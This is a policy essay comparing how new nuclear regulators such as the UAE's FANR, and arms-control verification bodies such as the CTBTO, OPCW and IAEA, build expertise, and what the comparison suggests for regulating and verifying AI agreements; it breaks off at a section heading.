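A country buying its first nuclear power station has to create a regulator before it has any reactors to regulate. The regulator's officials must judge a reactor that the foreign supplier's engineers understand far better than they do. A finance ministry that has to assess a foreign AI model is at the same disadvantage, but a country new to nuclear power gets ten years or more to prepare.

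The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, first published advice in 2007 on how countries can prepare for nuclear power. The current edition, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), divides the work into three phases. In the first, the country studies whether it wants nuclear power at all. If it does, in the second phase it passes the necessary laws, sets up a regulator and gets ready to negotiate with suppliers. In the third, it signs a contract, builds the plant and prepares to run it. Each phase ends at a "milestone", which the country reaches when it has finished that phase's work, however long that takes.

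In every phase the country works on the same 19 issues, including safety, financing, law, the regulator, training, radioactive waste and the electricity grid. The IAEA warns that neglecting any of them could cause expensive delays or make the project fail. It estimates that the three phases take at least 10 to 15 years in total, which may be optimistic. Its safety guide SSG-16, *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*, gives the same estimate for "optimum conditions", but the guide's average lengths for the three phases add up to 11 to 20 years.

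### What the regulator needs in each phase

SSG-16 recommends 197 actions to governments, regulators and plant operators. The table summarises those that matter most for the regulator.

| Phase | Average length | What the regulator needs by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deciding whether to have nuclear power | 1–3 years | Candidates for its senior posts, who have begun to study nuclear regulation |
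| 2. Preparing for a contract | 3–7 years | Legal independence, money, managers and key experts, a licensing procedure, and the safety rules that suppliers must meet |
| 3. Building the plant | 7–10 years | A full set of rules, and staff who can judge the design, inspect factories and the site, and decide whether the plant may start |

In the second phase the regulator has to choose between detailed rules and broad goals. Inspectors can check a plant against detailed rules fairly easily, but writing and updating those rules takes many staff. With broad goals the regulator writes much less and the operator decides how to meet them, but the regulator's staff must be highly skilled to tell whether the operator's solution works. Judging AI test results takes the same kind of skill when the rules don't say what counts as passing.

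Many newcomers have saved time by adopting the rules of the country that supplied the reactor. The supplier already knows those rules, and its home regulator has licensed a similar plant under them. But the newcomer has to keep up with every change the other country makes to the rules, and may have to reconcile two systems if it buys its next reactor elsewhere. A country that copies the EU's AI Act takes on a similar burden.

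The IAEA also advises new regulators to form links with experienced ones, and says the new regulators need staff "capable of absorbing the knowledge transferred". Cohen and Levinthal described the same ability in firms and called it absorptive capacity.

### The review missions

The IAEA sends teams to check a country's progress, but only if the government invites them. An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review covers all 19 issues and involves everyone with a part in the programme. The teams combine IAEA staff with outside specialists, according to an interview in Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA then uses the findings to draw up a work plan for the country, according to its *Milestones Approach*. The agency did 19 of these reviews between the 2015 and 2024 editions of its advice.

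A separate mission, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, examines the regulator. Senior regulators from other countries compare the regulator's work with IAEA standards and make recommendations. Follow-up missions show whether the regulator acted on them. *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* (2016) reports 56 first missions and 16 follow-ups between 2006 and 2015. Most of the regulators reviewed had not had a follow-up by 2015, although it was too early for those reviewed most recently.

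Unlike aviation audits, these reviews produce no score, and the IAEA tells readers not to compare countries by the number of recommendations they receive. Regulators therefore have no score to maximize, but a foreign government can't easily tell which of two regulators is better.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates adopted a nuclear policy in April 2008 and founded its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), in September 2009. Three months later the new state nuclear company, ENEC, chose a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah. FANR can hardly have had time to write the safety rules for bidders that SSG-16 now recommends.

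FANR quickly recruited experienced people from abroad, mostly from countries with long-established nuclear regulators. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), FANR had 128 employees by September 2011, 27 of them in the nuclear safety department, and many posts were still vacant. It planned to expand that department to 48 people by the end of 2013.

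Those 27 people already had to review ENEC's huge application for permission to build, submitted in December 2010. They had help from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which assesses reactors for the South Korean government and had signed a cooperation agreement with FANR in May 2010. KINS had reviewed the reference plant, Shin-Kori 3 and 4, a Korean station of the same design. FANR could draw on that work and concentrate on what was different at Barakah, such as the site. Korean rules also resemble American ones, which made it easier for FANR to write its own rules from American and IAEA texts.

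ENEC wanted to start pouring concrete on 1 July 2012, and the government had made clear its interest in nuclear power. When 13 foreign regulators reviewed FANR in December 2011, they asked whether it could build up its staff fast enough and how people would react if it delayed the project. FANR's managers assured the reviewers that they would not compromise on safety to meet ENEC's timetable.

FANR granted the construction licence in July 2012, almost exactly when ENEC wanted it. FANR may have reviewed the application efficiently, or it may have yielded to the pressure, and we can't tell which from the date alone. It issued the first operating licence in February 2020, nearly three years after ENEC had planned to begin commercial operation. The process took just under 12 years from policy to operating licence.

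The Emirates also wanted to replace foreign staff with its own citizens. In 2011 it was paying for 166 students to study nuclear subjects at home and abroad. In return, the students had to work for FANR or ENEC for five years, and could choose between the two on comparable terms. The IAEA reviewers praised this arrangement, which keeps the operator from attracting all the best graduates with higher pay.

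The table shows how the workforce changed. The later figures all come from FANR's own reports and briefings, as relayed by Gulf News for 2016 (*Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce*), Emirates 24/7 for 2018, TRENDS MENA for 2022 (*Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce*), Rasheed for 2024 (*76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*), and Aletihad (*UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals*, 2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

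| Date | Employees | Emirati share | Foreign employees (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 128 | – | – |
| 2016 | – | 62% | – |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 64 |
| 2024 | 254 | 76% | 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 51 |

The Emirati share of FANR's staff rose steadily, but it doesn't measure skill, only citizenship. The share among nuclear inspectors, now 78 percent, is more useful. The staff totals also include people who don't work on Barakah, because FANR also regulates radioactive material in hospitals, research and industry, according to ENEC's *Nuclear Regulation*.

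None of these sources gives FANR's budget, but its estimate of the work needed to review the construction application gives some idea of the scale. FANR expected the review to take about 36 person-years, or 24 people working full-time for 18 months, and it bought half of that work from consultants.

### The intelligent customer

A regulator that buys half its analysis might just sign what its consultants write. To prevent this, nuclear regulators try to be "intelligent customers", which means they can specify the analysis they need, judge the result, and take responsibility for the decision.

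Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a reactor's cooling system would still work if the sea became unusually warm. It can pay a consultant to do the calculation, but it has to specify how warm the water gets, for how long, and which pumps have failed. Someone on its staff also has to notice if the consultant assumed that every pump was working. The regulator then decides whether the safety margin is large enough, and it remains responsible if that decision is wrong.

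The IAEA guide SSG-16 sets out the same requirements in general terms. A regulator needs enough knowledgeable staff to supervise and evaluate outside work, and it remains responsible even when it uses outside support. If experts disagree about a very unlikely but disastrous event, the IAEA wants the regulator to decide cautiously.

FANR divided its consultants' work into packages and had its senior staff assess each one. Its own staff were responsible for the final safety reports, and it created the post of chief scientist to resolve disputes between experts. The IAEA reviewers were satisfied that FANR could act as an intelligent customer. They relied partly on interviews at ENEC, which largely confirmed this, but these are weak evidence because FANR regulates ENEC.

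The reviewers were less satisfied with a smaller matter, how FANR approved firms that measure workers' radiation doses. FANR accepted firms that a recognised foreign body, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, had approved. The reviewers found that this didn't fully meet international standards and told FANR to set its own criteria. FANR could still use the British approval as evidence that a firm met those criteria.

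A finance ministry that hires a contractor to evaluate an AI model would likewise have to specify that the flaws be planted in old payments software. Otherwise, the contractor could precisely measure how the model performs on the wrong kind of software.

### Technical support organisations and the supplier's country

Nuclear regulators often get outside analysis from technical support organisations, which may be dedicated public bodies, research centres, universities or engineering firms. These organisations run independent safety calculations, do research and train staff. The IAEA accepts that a new regulator will depend on foreign ones at first, but wants the country to develop its own expertise over time.

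These organisations can have conflicts of interest, because few people understand a particular reactor and many of them have worked for the company that sells it. The IAEA therefore advises that the regulator's support should be independent of the operator's. FANR made bidders identify possible conflicts and required consultants to disclose any new ones immediately. Disclosure lets the regulator discount biased advice only if someone on its staff can recognise the bias.

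The conflict is harder to avoid when the supplier's country also helps the regulator. Bangladesh is building its first nuclear power station with reactors from Rosatom, the Russian state company, and Russia's nuclear regulator has advised its Bangladeshi counterpart. In Türkiye, Rosatom is building the first station and owns it through a subsidiary. If the Turkish regulator takes advice from Russia, it relies on the government that owns the station's operator.

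An IAEA presentation described Bangladesh as preparing to load fuel in mid-2025 and Türkiye as close to commissioning its first units. These were expectations, so they don't show whether either plant is now producing electricity.

The supplier's country has reasons to be lenient, because its government wants the export and its regulator would be embarrassed if a foreign regulator found a flaw in a design it had approved. But the supplier country's regulator also knows the design's weak points better than anyone else, and if similar reactors are running at home, it has good reason to care about their faults. The IAEA recommends cooperating with it. The warning about advising both sides doesn't rule this out, because the supplier and its national regulator are usually separate organisations.

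The Emirates also took advice from its supplier's country, so its case differs from Bangladesh's only in degree. But FANR had other sources of advice, which might have caught something KINS overlooked. By the end of 2011 it had agreements with the American and Finnish regulators, contracts with three groups of consultants, and senior employees from several countries. Bangladesh also has helpers besides Russia, now including FANR, which has reviewed Bangladesh's controls on nuclear imports and exports, according to Aletihad.

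A government that relies on an AI developer's system card may have no second source at all.

### Competent regulators or completed checklists?

By 2024, two countries that had followed the Milestones approach, the United Arab Emirates and Belarus, had started their first reactors. This shows the approach can produce a regulator that completes a licensing process. But these are only two cases, and nobody knows how either country would have done without the IAEA's advice.

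As in aviation, serious accidents are so rare that a country's safety record is weak evidence of how good its regulator is. Even if weak regulation raised the risk to one accident per thousand years of reactor operation, which would be alarmingly high, Barakah's four reactors would have an accident only about once every 250 years on average.

The review missions provide better evidence, because they sometimes lead to changes. In 2006 an IAEA mission found that Emirati law didn't clearly define the roles of the country's five radiation regulators. A 2009 law merged them into a single regulator, FANR. In 2011 a review team concluded that the country had largely carried out the earlier recommendations, but it also found gaps, such as the lack of a system for recovering lost radioactive sources.

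Even so, the 2011 mission lasted only ten days. There was no reactor to inspect, so the reviewers watched FANR's staff inspect a medical facility and an industrial one. They judged FANR's independence satisfactory "to the extent the Team can assess", relying partly on assurances from its managers. The reviewers could hardly have done much more at that stage, but managers who would give in to pressure might well have given the same assurances.

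The IAEA acknowledges that in some countries the regulator has developed more slowly than the rest of the nuclear programme. A government can pass a law and appoint a board in a year, but training an engineer to assess a reactor takes much longer. The agency expects small modular reactors to make it even harder for regulators to keep up, because suppliers could install them faster than large ones.

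The best test of a regulator is what it does once a plant is running. FANR carried out 36 inspections at Barakah, which took almost 1,300 person-days, or about 36 person-days each, so they were clearly more than brief visits with a checklist. But the figures are FANR's own, and they don't include what the inspectors found or whether the operator had to change anything. There is good evidence that the approach can produce a functioning institution with laws, staff and procedures, but much less evidence about how well that institution judges risk.

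### Where the nuclear comparison stops

The government of a country new to nuclear power can postpone the contract for a plant if its regulator isn't ready, and nothing dangerous happens in the meantime. If the regulator doubts that the finished plant is safe, it can withhold the operating licence. In most countries, an AI developer needs neither a local site nor a licence to offer a new model, so people may start using it on the day of its release, before any official has read the system card.

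Reactors also change little over their 40 to 60 years of operation, so what an inspector learns about a plant in the first year will still be useful in the twentieth. FANR took about 19 months to review the construction application. In less than five months of 2026, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and then to Mythos 5.1. A review of Mythos Preview as thorough as FANR's would have been out of date long before it was finished.

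An AI regulator would also lack two of FANR's main advantages. The first was the Korean review of the reference plant. The closest equivalent for AI is a British test report, which is not an approval. The second was the supply of experienced regulators it could hire from abroad.

Some nuclear methods would still work for AI where a government controls the next step. SSG-16 recommends "hold points", stages at which the builder must stop until the regulator has checked the work so far. A bank supervisor could set a hold point before a bank connects a new model to its payments system, and another whenever the developer changes the model. The developer could still release the model without asking, but before using it for payments, the bank would have to show that the payments system would keep running if the model failed.

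A government could also copy the Emirati scholarships, which offer training in return for five years of public service. It should expect the training to take a long time. FANR had a working core of experts within two years because it could hire foreigners, but foreigners still made up about a fifth of its staff more than 16 years after its founding.

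## How do states with few experts take part in arms-control verification?

A nuclear regulator inspects a plant whose owner needs a licence and so has a reason to cooperate. In arms control, verification means checking whether another government is keeping its promises, and a government that cheats will try to hide it. Verification can take laboratories, satellites or sensors on several continents, which few states have. Treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and nuclear material therefore each divide this work differently between the member states and an international organisation.

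| | Nuclear test ban | Chemical weapons | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | An international network of sensors | States declare their chemicals and plants, and international inspectors check | States keep accounts of their material, and international inspectors check |
| Who analyses it | A shared data centre, and national centres that want to | Inspectors, with laboratories in several countries | The agency's inspectors and analysts |
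| Who judges | Each state for itself | An elected council of states, though investigators can name users of chemical weapons in Syria | The agency's staff, then a board of 35 states |
| What a state needs at home | Someone who can interpret the data | A national authority and a criminal law | An accounting system, unless it has very little material |

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's monitoring system provisionally.

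The CTBTO's full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations that met the technical requirements by the end of 2025. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground, others pick up sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Vibrations and sound can show where and when an explosion happened, but only radioactive traces can prove that it was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion also shakes the ground.

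The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers search for possible explosions and analysts review the results. Member states receive both the raw data and the analysis. The treaty leaves each state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A state can also have the centre filter events by that state's own criteria, free of charge, under the treaty's protocol (reprinted in CTBTO 2023). A small country with no seismometers could, for instance, ask for every shallow event near a particular test site.

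No small country could build such a system. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives a budget of $139 million for 2025 and a staff of 340 from 92 countries. Split evenly, the budget would cost each signatory about $745,000 a year, but the poorest pay far less because contributions depend largely on national income.

A national data centre receives the data for a government and advises it on what they mean. It can be a small team that already does similar work. Jamaica's is the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. By mid-2025 about 2,000 people in 153 states had access to the data, while 34 signatories had no access. The number of states with a working centre must be lower, since CTBTO says some states with access make little use of it.

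CTBTO gives national centres free software, called "NDC in a box", for examining the data and combining them with recordings from their own stations. It also donates computer equipment, mainly to poor, landlocked and small island states. Since 2022 it has helped 17 states set up or revive a centre, most recently Somalia and Latvia. About 560 people attended 24 training events in 2025. The courses include a two-week introduction to radioactivity data, described in CTBTO's *Training Course on NDC Capacity Building*.

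These figures measure effort better than ability. The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 people since 1999, or about 68 per signatory. But that total includes people who run monitoring stations, and many trainees have presumably changed jobs. The CTBTO has begun interviewing staff at the new centres and checking how much data they use, which should be more informative.

Some small states also help supervise the data centre. Experts from Bolivia, Egypt and Mauritania were among the six outsiders who evaluated its large technical trial in 2024. In 2025 the CTBTO helped experts from 16 states, including Kenya and Madagascar, take part in the working group that reviews its methods. That year the group approved a machine-learning program to produce the first list of events for analysts to review.

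Poor states have more trouble maintaining the sensors on their own territory. Each host has to pay for the upkeep of its auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network. Several developing countries have not managed this, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for some of the repairs. A shared system can lose evidence when a poorer member can't afford repairs.

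### How the system handled a North Korean test

North Korea carried out its sixth nuclear test on 3 September 2017. CTBTO (2017) reports that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection. Member states could see the data at once, the first automatic analysis after about an hour, and better versions after four and six hours. They attended a technical briefing that day, according to CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017). On 5 September, the CTBTO released a bulletin that human analysts had checked.

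On the day of North Korea's test, CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, carefully called it an "unusual seismic event" in a statement (CTBTO, 2017). In the fuller text, published in Scoop as *CTBTO Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo on the unusual seismic event* (2017), he discussed what it would mean "if confirmed as a nuclear test". The analysts later described the event as consistent with a man-made explosion. When Zerbo condemned the test, he called it "announced" because North Korea had said it was nuclear.

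Other governments had to take the last step themselves. Ireland's seismic network recorded the vibrations, and Irish scientists found them consistent with North Korea's announcement, according to a notice from the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies (DIAS, *3rd September 2017*, 2017). They needed only ordinary seismology for this. Radioactive evidence can take much longer to detect, or may never be found. After North Korea's 2013 test, the CTBTO's monitoring network detected radioactive xenon about 55 days later (CTBTO, 2016).

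Three weeks after the 2017 test, China's earthquake administration called a much smaller tremor a "suspected explosion" while CTBTO analysts were still examining the event, which was about 50 kilometres from the earlier tests, The Himalayan Times reported. The Chinese agency later decided that the tremor was natural. A second opinion is useful because a government that had relied on the first Chinese statement could have wrongly announced a nuclear test.

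The network has become more precise. In 2006, 22 stations located North Korea's first nuclear test to within 880 square kilometres. In 2017, 189 stations located another North Korean test to within 109 square kilometres. CTBTO attributes the improvement partly to the greater number of stations and partly to the bigger explosion. If the treaty were in force, members could also request an on-site inspection to settle whether a test had taken place. Until then, if a state denied a test, other governments would have only the sensor data and their own intelligence to rely on.

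### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants, but it depends on governments to tell it which plants to inspect. Every member must have a national authority that deals with the OPCW. Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and handles declarations, inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

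Members must also pass laws, because a treaty usually binds only the state. Without a law, officials may be unable to make a company declare its chemicals, and prosecutors may be unable to charge someone for making nerve gas. The OPCW lists "initial measures" that even a state with no chemical industry needs, including definitions, penalties, controls on imports and exports, and the national authority.

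In October 2003, when only about a third of OPCW members had laws covering all the key areas, the members agreed on an action plan. States without an authority or a law were to say what help they needed and set dates for finishing the work, with a target of November 2005. The OPCW's staff and better-prepared members offered to help with drafting.

Progress was slow. OPCW (2021) counted 119 states whose laws covered all the initial measures, and 35 that had reported no law. By July 2025, 130 states had laws covering all the measures and 27 had reported none, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The number of states reporting a law had risen by only two in a year, according to a statement from non-governmental organisations published by OPCW (2025).

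By contrast, 192 of the 193 members now have a national authority. At least 62 states therefore have an authority but not a complete set of laws. Giving an authority powers takes lawyers and parliamentary time.

Even these figures come from governments' own reports. In 2025 only nine of the 27 states without a reported law answered the OPCW's request for an update. Other states reported less complete laws than they had the year before, partly because they kept poor records. Some cited staff shortages, high turnover, and a lack of technical expertise. The OPCW reviews draft laws on request and pairs national authorities with more experienced ones. It started discussing five new partnerships in the year to July 2025.

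A state with no chemists can still get a sample analysed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples to laboratories in several countries that have passed its proficiency tests, so that no single government controls the result. After someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to check its findings. In April, the laboratories confirmed which nerve agent had been used, but the OPCW did not say who had used it. By then, more than 20 governments had expelled Russian diplomats, largely because of what Britain had told them.

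In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Small states therefore don't have to carry out this difficult work themselves, but governments that dislike a finding now have a reason to attack the organisation, and Russia has done so repeatedly.

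### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, which also advises new nuclear regulators, checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each state has to keep accounts of its material. Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 350. Its books should show 450 kilograms. If the plant can find only 448, the state has to report the missing two kilograms, and the IAEA has to judge whether measurement errors could explain them. Inspectors weigh samples, check seals and review camera footage to verify the accounts.

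About a hundred states have so little nuclear material that they have signed a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of these duties. This spares a country with a few radioactive sources in hospitals and no reactor from building an accounting office it doesn't need. But in its original form the protocol also removed the duty to provide an initial inventory and the IAEA's routine right to inspect, so the agency could hardly check whether a state had so little. In 2005 the agency's board restored both for new protocols and asked states with old ones to change them. Some took many years to do so, including Saudi Arabia, which kept the old version until 2024, while it was building its first research reactor.

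The IAEA's staff reach a conclusion about each state every year, and its Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations. In September 2005 the board found, by 22 votes to one, that Iran had done so. Twelve members abstained, including Sri Lanka and Tunisia. Such countries don't have to inspect an enrichment plant themselves, but when they sit on the board they need someone who can assess the inspectors' report.

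### Iraq, 2002–2003

Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq kept acceptable accounts of its declared nuclear material while secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. Inspectors discovered and dismantled that programme after the war, and left the country in 1998. They returned in November 2002, after the United Nations Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, dealt with nuclear weapons, while a UN commission under Hans Blix dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

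The United States claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of its evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Secretary of State Colin Powell admitted to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that experts disagreed about the tubes, but argued that Iraq had specified them far more precisely than rockets required.

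The inspectors examined the tubes, visited the rocket factory, interviewed engineers and read Iraqi design records, which a foreign ministry in Santiago or Luanda could not have done. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have been able to adapt them for that use. He also answered Powell's argument about precision by explaining that Iraq had copied its rockets from a few imported ones, and that its engineers had repeatedly tightened the specifications when the copies worked badly.

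At the same meeting he dismissed the documents behind reports that Iraq had recently bought uranium from Niger. The US had given the documents to the IAEA only in February, after the agency asked for evidence. An IAEA official soon found mistakes in them using an internet search. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Almost any government had staff who could have discovered that, but few had the letter. The finding covered only these documents. Britain said it had separate intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which it did not share with the inspectors.

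The inspectors could not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. Blix's teams made 731 inspections at 411 sites before they withdrew in March, and found no stockpiles. But Iraq had too few records to show that it had destroyed all the anthrax and nerve agent it once had. Blix told the Council that missing records did not mean the weapons existed, but that he could not rule them out. He wanted several more months for inspections. The inspectors could not tell governments whether the remaining doubt justified a war.

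Governments that heard the same inspectors' reports decided differently. Spain and Bulgaria supported the United States. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan would not commit their votes to a resolution opening the way to war, and its sponsors withdrew it on 17 March. The reports gave these six governments a respectable reason to resist American pressure, but other reasons must also have mattered, because many of their voters opposed the war and France had threatened a veto.

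The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003 anyway. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The IAEA's inspectors had been right about the tubes, although the United States spent far more on intelligence than the IAEA spent on inspections.

### What states could delegate

States could safely leave most of the technical work to organisations that reported to many governments and stated the limits of their evidence. Ireland relied on such an organisation for sensor data from Asia, and Chile did so for measurements of aluminium tubes.

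States with few experts cannot delegate control over their own territory. Only a country's own parliament can make it a crime to produce nerve gas there, and the IAEA needs somebody in each country to account for its uranium.

Governments also needed someone who could judge how much a finding established. In 2017, that person had to know that "consistent with a man-made explosion" doesn't mean "nuclear". In 2003, they had to notice that Powell had mentioned a disagreement among experts, and ask what the doubters thought. A few well-trained people can do this without a large intelligence service. Canada got much of its intelligence on Iraq from its allies, but had a small assessment office in Ottawa. Alan Barnes, who led the office's work on the Middle East, later wrote that his analysts had read the allied reports and doubted that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes. He was describing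 his own team's success, so his account deserves some caution, but Canada did stay out of the invasion.

A state's own experts matter most when a powerful state makes an accusation and the accused denies it. After North Korea's 2017 nuclear test, a test-ban treaty signatory without a national data centre lost very little, because North Korea had announced the test itself. In 2003 Iraq denied having banned weapons, and a government with nobody to assess the inspectors' reports had to decide whom to believe on other grounds, such as its alliances or what Washington might do to its trade.

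## Could most states check compliance with an agreement on AI?

Inspectors of advanced AI would have no list of banned models to check for, because no international agreement in force limits the models a country may train. The inspectors who went to Iraq, by contrast, knew which weapons the Security Council had banned.

The closest existing agreement is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).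 The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

The convention requires its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI. According to the Council of Europe, the convention excludes national defence and most research and development, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A conference of officials would review how members carry it out, which is closer to peer review than to inspection. Most countries had no part in writing the text. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate it, and none was African, as Schwab and colleagues point out.

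In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Neither includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the emergency channel was still not working in mid-November. The two presidents met again a few days later and agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this agreement on television, but neither side put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

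The American and Chinese governments would both struggle to supply the channel with information. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and China divides supervision among several agencies, some of which lack technical skills, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

Also in November, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the smuggling of sensitive technology. The declaration does not aim to limit AI models, but the same cooperation could later help to trace chips.

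### What inspectors would look for

A trained model is a computer file that fits on a few disks, so inspectors could hardly search a country for it. Training a frontier model, however, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods under export control has between six and 59 manufacturers. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore begin with chips.

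*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a simple system for checking compliance. Every advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and each state would tell an international organisation where its chips are. The system would aim to detect large numbers of chips at undeclared places, but it would not by itself reveal what the declared chips were doing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, go further. On their account, a verifier has to confirm four claims:

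1. The declared computing work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim the verifier checks least well. Perfect records from every declared site would therefore do little to show compliance if nobody were looking for hidden sites.

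Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each help check all four claims. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Many of the technical devices don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and Baker and colleagues base their optimism about the technical methods on outlines, a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

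*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's chips and the outside world at the connection it passes through. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what the chips were used for, but someone would still have to compare them with the owner's declaration. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres today, but visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

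The most far-reaching plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If each H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity, 16 of them would take almost five years to reach the banned level, so unmonitored groups this small would be fairly harmless by this measure.

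### What a member state would have to understand

Every state would first have to declare its chips and data centres. The work involved depends on the size of site the agreement covers. If it covers only sites with thousands of chips, as in the RAND paper, most states would have little or nothing to declare. An official would need to know which chips count, and then ask customs, electricity companies and data centre owners. Under the 16-chip rule, a university or hospital might have to move its chips to a monitored site, and many more countries would need a proper inventory.

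Detecting a violation means noticing something that doesn't match a declaration, such as missing chips or a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a town. Intelligence agencies would do much of this work, but a small state knows its own territory best. It would need to understand that foreign companies can rent chips over the internet, so the owner of a local data centre may not know what a customer is training. A state with no AI industry could also offer whistleblowers a safe place to live, since it has no developer to protect.

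Inspectors at a data centre could compare chip identifiers with the register, check activity logs and examine records of large training runs, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). The host would need to know what the inspectors may see and copy, because the same computers hold trade secrets and private data. Other members would need to know what the inspectors could not have detected, such as false entries in a log that has no gaps.

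Some proposed methods would protect secrets by running an agreed test inside a secure computer that reports only whether the model passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. Members receiving the result would have to understand what the test measures. An outsider can follow the reasoning with some arithmetic if the agreement limits computing, but if it requires developers to show that a model can't help make biological weapons, members face all the difficulties of interpreting evaluations. Baker and colleagues stress that checking compliance with a technical rule is a separate problem from deciding whether the rule reduces the danger.

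Someone then has to judge whether the evidence amounts to a violation. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, but could later admit other states with significant power. The two countries would also independently verify each other's compliance. This design reflects who builds frontier models and makes it easier to change the agreement quickly. But most states would have no vote on the evidence, so their expertise would matter much less than under an agreement modelled on the IAEA, whose board has 35 members.

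The final step is to respond to the evidence. If it is unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask for an explanation, then investigate further, then demand stricter monitoring or a temporary halt at the site. Clear violations could lead to sanctions, a ban on chip exports or, in extreme cases, cyberattacks or military force. A government asked to join such measures would need to know whether the evidence implicates a company, its cloud provider or the state, because punishing a country for a crime its government was trying to stop would discourage honest reporting.

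### A 90-day gap in the records

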